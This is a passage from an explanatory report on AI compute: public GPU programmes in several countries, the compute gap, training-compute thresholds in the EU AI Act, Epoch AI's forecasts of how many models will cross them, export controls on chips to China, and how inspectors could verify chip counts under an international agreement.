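| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 GPUs in private data centres by late 2025, at subsidised rents | Selection of a few model developers, plus access for other approved users |

The US programme started far smaller than its planners wanted. In January 2023, a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. A year later, the National Science Foundation began a pilot with existing machines and contributions from companies, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. The agency selected 35 projects in the first round. Applicants had to be based in the United States, explain why they needed the resources, and show that they were ready to use them. The first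 call also favoured subjects such as AI safety and health.

In Britain, researchers and small companies can request up to 10,000 GPU-hours through the simplest route into the AI Research Resource (AIRR), enough to run about 14 GPUs for a month. Larger projects compete in themed calls for proposals. The government's AI plan of January 2025 also proposed letting programme directors assign large amounts of compute to national priorities. A director could act faster than a review panel, but applicants would have less protection against one person's preferences.

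EuroHPC sorts companies' requests by size. A start-up that is new to supercomputers can get 5,000 GPU-hours within days on a first-come, first-served basis. More experienced companies can ask for up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a second quick route, and experts assess larger requests for quality and likely impact. The quick routes save small companies from writing long proposals, though 50,000 GPU-hours is only enough to run about 69 GPUs for a month.

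India concentrates its support much more. The government approved about $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and pays up to 40% of the bill when approved users rent GPUs from private cloud companies. It also invited proposals to build Indian AI models, received 506, and had chosen 12 developers, or about 2%, by September 2025. The first, Sarvam AI, was to receive 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, or 360 times the limit of EuroHPC's second quick route.

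The European Union also received more requests than it planned to support when it asked who wanted to build AI gigafactories, which are publicly supported data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It planned up to five and received 76 expressions of interest. Together these proposed about three million chips, six times the roughly 500,000 that five sites would hold. The expressions of interest were not binding, and some applicants may have asked for more than they could finance.

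### The gap between countries, and between universities and companies

Most countries have almost no AI compute of their own. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Pilz and colleagues estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the combined performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data covered only a small part of the world's capacity, and Chinese operators disclose less than American ones, so China's true share could be different.

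A country without data centres can rent compute abroad, as many users do. After the November rule, companies in Southeast Asia can still use American cloud services, and Hendrichs thinks the rule instead hurts the region's "ambition to be the place where the computing sits". But a renter depends on a foreign company's prices and a foreign government's rules, as Chinese companies have just discovered.

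The gap between universities and companies has also widened. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become rarer in research that needs the most compute, especially on large general-purpose models. The timing fits a shortage of compute, but companies also hired many academics and had more data, so compute is probably not the only cause.

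*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that many had access to between one and eight GPUs. It also showed that academics can do more with so few GPUs than people often assume. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four GPUs could train it in 18 days with more efficient methods. Models of this size are useful for studying how models learn, but they are tiny compared with current commercial models.

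Public machines are also much smaller than those of the leading developers. Isambard-AI is about as fast as 5,400 H100s, or 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and it serves many projects at once. The British government plans to make its research resource 20 times as large by 2030. To do so, it must expand the resource about 1.8-fold a year, while sales of AI compute have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock keeps growing at that rate, it will be almost 100 times as large after five years, and British researchers' share of it will shrink even if the government meets its target.

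## How are compute forecasts used in governing AI?

Compute governance uses rules on chips and computing capacity to steer how people develop and use AI. These rules include export controls, legal duties for developers of very large models, and proposed international limits on training. People who design them need forecasts of how many models a law will cover, how much a chip sale will add to China's capacity, or how many chips inspectors will have to find.

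### Why regulators look at chips

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern. They give four reasons:

- **Detectable:** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023.
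- **Excludable:** Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- **Quantifiable:** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Nobody can measure a researcher's talent as easily.
- **Made by few firms:** Almost all leading chips depend on TSMC and ASML, so governments have only a few companies to deal with.

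The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and rates data, algorithms and talent no higher than "medium" on any. It argues that governments could use control over compute to see who is building advanced AI, direct resources towards beneficial projects and stop developers who break the rules. Its examples include an international chip registry and hardware that requires several parties to consent before a large training run can start.

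A government could instead regulate only how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues think this would not prevent the worst harms, because a copy of a model can run on a few chips that regulators would struggle to find, and thieves can steal a model its developer never released. They still expect any system to include rules on use. They also warn that compute governance can threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

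### What training compute misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of this progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in three years at the slower rate and about 7 × 10²² at the faster one. Increasingly capable models would therefore fall below a fixed limit on training compute.

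Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold only to select models for closer examination, and updating it as technology changes. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that developers may try to stay under the threshold instead of reducing risk, and that models above it may be no more dangerous than models below it. Cohere develops AI models and could save money under lighter rules, but neither point depends on its motives.

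Another objection to training thresholds is that developers now gain capability by using more compute when a model runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes models that reason for longer or produce many answers and choose among them. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses extra compute for each answer. A training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover the second model.

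Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or control models while they run. Cloud companies already sell technology that could support 15 of them, but he judged none adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself. Most of the ratings are one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training runs does.

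As developers shift compute towards running models, thresholds based on training compute lose more of their usefulness than chip counts do, because training and running models both need accelerators. A forecast of a country's total compute remains useful whether its developers use it to train models or run them.

### The threshold in European law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the law firm Freshfields, the developer must then notify the European Commission and supply information such as the estimated compute. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the US government has since revoked it.

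Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had strong powers to enforce the European threshold. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

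Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider training compute the best available first filter, partly because regulators can measure it early in a model's development. In practice, the developer has to forecast it. Suppose a company plans to train a model on 5,000 H100s for 60 days. If the chips average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run will use 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cross the 10²⁵ threshold. At 35%, it will use 0.90 × 10²⁵ and stay below. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run, before anyone knows the exact efficiency.

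### Forecasting how many models will cross a threshold

A regulator also has to know how many models to prepare for. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast this number in two stages. It first calculated the size of each future year's largest training run from the money spent on hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run.

For its starting values, Epoch AI assumed that the largest cluster at the start of 2025 cost about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100 including servers and networking, the middle of its price range, that buys about 83,000 chips. Running them for 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed gives about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the result is plausible.

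The next stage estimates how many other models come close to the largest. Epoch AI expressed the training compute of each notable model since 2010 as a fraction of the largest run at the time. It adjusted the distribution of these fractions for the number of models expected near the top, then drew random samples from it and counted those above the threshold.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises quickly because the threshold becomes a smaller fraction of the largest run. As an invented example, suppose developers release 100 models in a year and the largest takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 10% of the largest run, and perhaps ten models exceed it. If developers again release 100 models but the largest takes 10²⁸ FLOP, the same threshold is only 1% of the largest run, and perhaps 40 models exceed it.

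Epoch AI forecasts a median of about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. It also gives a low and a high scenario.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
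| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These scenarios differ almost ninefold by 2030, but even the low one would give a regulator many more models to examine. One solution is to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. In the median scenario, a threshold at 10% of the largest run would cover only about 11 new models in 2030. But it would exempt models that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier, and a developer might not know how large its rivals' runs were.

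The only other detailed forecast Epoch AI knew of appeared about a month earlier. It gives a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI expected about that many a year sooner. If Epoch AI's projected count grew at a steady rate from 2028 to 2030, it would reach about 140 by the end of 2028, near the top of the other forecast's 90% interval. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the earlier forecast gives a median of 165 models by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

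The totals also depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts only notable models with a new training run, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model. EU guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If a company modified a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the result would count as new if the modification used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not if it used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

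### Why the forecasts are hard to check

Many developers don't disclose their training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It gave only nine of the 33 its highest confidence rating.

When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example. An error of that size would put the true figure as low as about 2.9 × 10²⁵ or as high as about 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the model could be above or below the 10²⁶ threshold.

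The list included only two models with estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called the second estimate speculative. The list had no estimate for several other leading models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few firm figures, an outsider can't tell whether there were ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026, as Epoch AI forecast, or five or twenty.

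Epoch AI tested its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many models would exceed each of several compute thresholds in 2024 and was off by five models on average. Using data only up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. These errors are small for a forecast of 200 models but large for a forecast of ten. The test extended the trend in training compute directly, so it provides little evidence on whether the investment forecasts are sound. An older Epoch AI forecast predicted that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if growth continued, but the first such model it has identified is Grok-3, released in 2025.

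Mandatory reports to the Commission should help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing system of thresholds has an independent technical way to verify that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

### Forecasts in export policy

The most disputed number in export policy is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. To estimate it, analysts choose a unit of compute, add up each country's chips, then forecast new production, imports and smuggling.

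Even the current ratio of American to Chinese AI compute is uncertain. By the ownership estimates for the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers had about 14 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies. Counting smuggled chips lowers the ratio to between 5.5 and 10 to 1, and counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would lower it further.

Studies of chip sales to China then have to estimate what would happen without the sale. The table shows a simplified forecast for the end of 2026. It assumes that the world's stock grows to 56 million H100e, that the five American companies keep their 71% share (about 40 million), and that China starts with 1 million. It also assumes that Huawei makes 600,000 of its 910C chips, its reported target, which would add 480,000 H100e, and that the sale is for one million H200s.

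| Assumption | China's stock (H100e) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| No H200 sale | 1.5 million | 27 to 1 |
| H200s add to Huawei's chips | 2.5 million | 16 to 1 |
| H200s replace Huawei's chips | 2.0 million | 20 to 1 |

Selling H200s to China helps it most if Huawei can still sell every chip it makes, because the H200s then add to China's total supply. If Chinese companies would buy fewer Huawei chips as a result, China gains less, and Huawei loses revenue that it could have invested in better products. Two analysts who accept the same sales figures may therefore disagree about a sale, with one supporting it because they expect it to slow Huawei for years and the other opposing it because of its effect in 2026.

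The disagreement over the H20 is also about which unit to use, because the chip counts for about eight times as much when measured by memory bandwidth as when measured by processing speed. A study of China's ability to train models would therefore find a much smaller effect than a study of its ability to run them for a few users at a time.

The Commerce Department caps Nvidia's H200 sales to China at half of its US sales, partly to protect American supply. This cap doesn't require a forecast of Chinese production, and it falls automatically as American buyers move to newer chips. If they bought 800,000 H200s one year and 200,000 the next, the most Nvidia could sell to China would fall from 400,000 to 100,000. But the cap applies to each chip model separately, so it doesn't set the overall ratio of chip sales between the two countries.

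The department justified its November 2026 limit on remote access differently, as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. If the 758 H100s it allows ran for a year at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is just under the EU's threshold, though that may be a coincidence. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have capped each country in its middle group at 50,000 H100s, enough for a run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

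### How many chips are missing?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

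Other proposals would set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The level at which those four would ban a training run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know how many chips exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries declare their chips, let inspectors count them, and use cameras or other checks to make sure the chips stay in place. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

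Inspectors can confirm the chips a country declares, but they can only estimate the ones it doesn't. They subtract the declared number from an independent estimate of the total, so the whole error in the total carries over to the much smaller difference. For example, if analysts estimate that a country has 10 million H100e and it declares 9.5 million, the estimate of undeclared chips is 500,000 H100e, and an error of just 5% in the total would be as large as that estimate.

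| Possible error in the estimate of 10 million | Undeclared chips (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 1% either way | 400,000–600,000 |
| 5% either way | 0–1 million |
| 10% either way | 0–1.5 million |

The best estimate of undeclared chips is 500,000 in every row. With a 10% error in the total, the country may be hiding anywhere from none to 1.5 million. So an honest country could be falsely accused, and a dishonest one could blame the difference on a poor estimate.

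Current estimates for China are much less certain than this. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had between 1.3 million and 2.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If it had declared 1.5 million, up to 1.1 million more could have gone undeclared. Yet 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. Detecting 1,000 undeclared chips in a stock of 10 million would require an estimate accurate to 0.01%.

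Unlike improved sales estimates, chipmakers' production records could provide that accuracy if they listed every unit and inspectors could match serial numbers. Even then, inspectors couldn't account for chips that had failed and been thrown away without a record. If that had happened to 3% of 10 million chips, 300,000 would be missing for innocent reasons. A count also goes out of date quickly, because the world is adding about 3 million H100e a month if sales in 2026 follow the recent trend.

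Inspectors could also miss a banned run inside a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips did and a verifier checks the record, for example by repeating some of the work. If the verifier could account for 99% of the time of 100,000 H100s over 30 days, the remaining 1% would still be enough for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Physical inspections could begin immediately, but most of the other methods in their paper need years of development.

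### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People act on compute forecasts, and their actions can make the forecasts wrong. Buyers who expect a new export ban, for example, may stockpile. A Chinese company that normally buys 100,000 memory stacks a quarter and expects a ban in six months might buy 200,000 in each of the next two quarters and none in the following two. An analyst who fitted a trend to those first two quarters would see demand double, although the company bought no more than usual over the whole year. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled memory this way in late 2024.

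A forecast can influence investment in ways that make it more or less likely to come true. A forecast of strong demand may persuade a memory maker to build a factory, which lets AI companies buy the chips the forecast said they would. If a forecast of a shortage leads to the same factory, it may prevent the shortage and then look mistaken, even if the factory would never have opened without it.

New rules also change behaviour. If a threshold is expensive to cross, some developers will keep their models just below it or get more from them by other means, such as using extra compute for each answer. The number of models above the threshold would then fall below the forecast without any reduction in risk. Epoch AI's forecasting model leaves out the effects of regulation. An international agreement could have a similar problem, because a country that expected inspectors to count its chips would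 have a reason to hide some first.

Export controls may affect the Chinese chip output that analysts predict. If the US government restricts chip sales to China because it expects Huawei to remain weak, the Chinese government has more reason to support Huawei, which may then grow faster. Forecasters can make this effect easier to judge by publishing two forecasts, one under current policy and one under the proposed rule.

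### Who makes the forecasts

The people who forecast compute often also advise governments on using it. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the 2024 paper arguing for compute governance and the paper defending training thresholds, as well as the study of thresholds for the European Commission. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, also worked on the Commission study. Epoch AI's model-count forecast thanks Alexander Erben, who co-wrote the Commission study, for his comments, and an official from the British government's technology department for his support throughout the project. According to JRC (2025), the Commission's research service, the series that includes the study informed the official guidelines for developers.

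This overlap exists partly because few people study the subject, and it gives regulators access to expertise. But it also means that when a forecast, a policy paper and a government study agree, they may not be three independent judgements. Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim wrote his 2024 papers, have also both received funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about the risks of advanced AI that is now called Coefficient Giving.

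Other authors have interests of their own. Five of the 19 people who wrote the 2024 case for compute governance listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a large developer can more easily afford to comply with reporting rules than a small one. The paper includes a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of its authors' employers. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, and their proposed ban is the strictest of the four proposals that set thresholds. Nvidia benefits if governments believe that Huawei will soon replace any chips Nvidia can't sell in China.

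None of these interests means that a forecast is wrong. They matter most where the data support a wide range of assumptions, such as how many Huawei chips an H200 sale would replace or how many developers will train models near the largest scale. Epoch AI published an interactive version of its model-count forecast that lets readers explore the results. A government that relies on an export forecast could ask for an interactive version too, and have someone with opposing interests choose the uncertain inputs.
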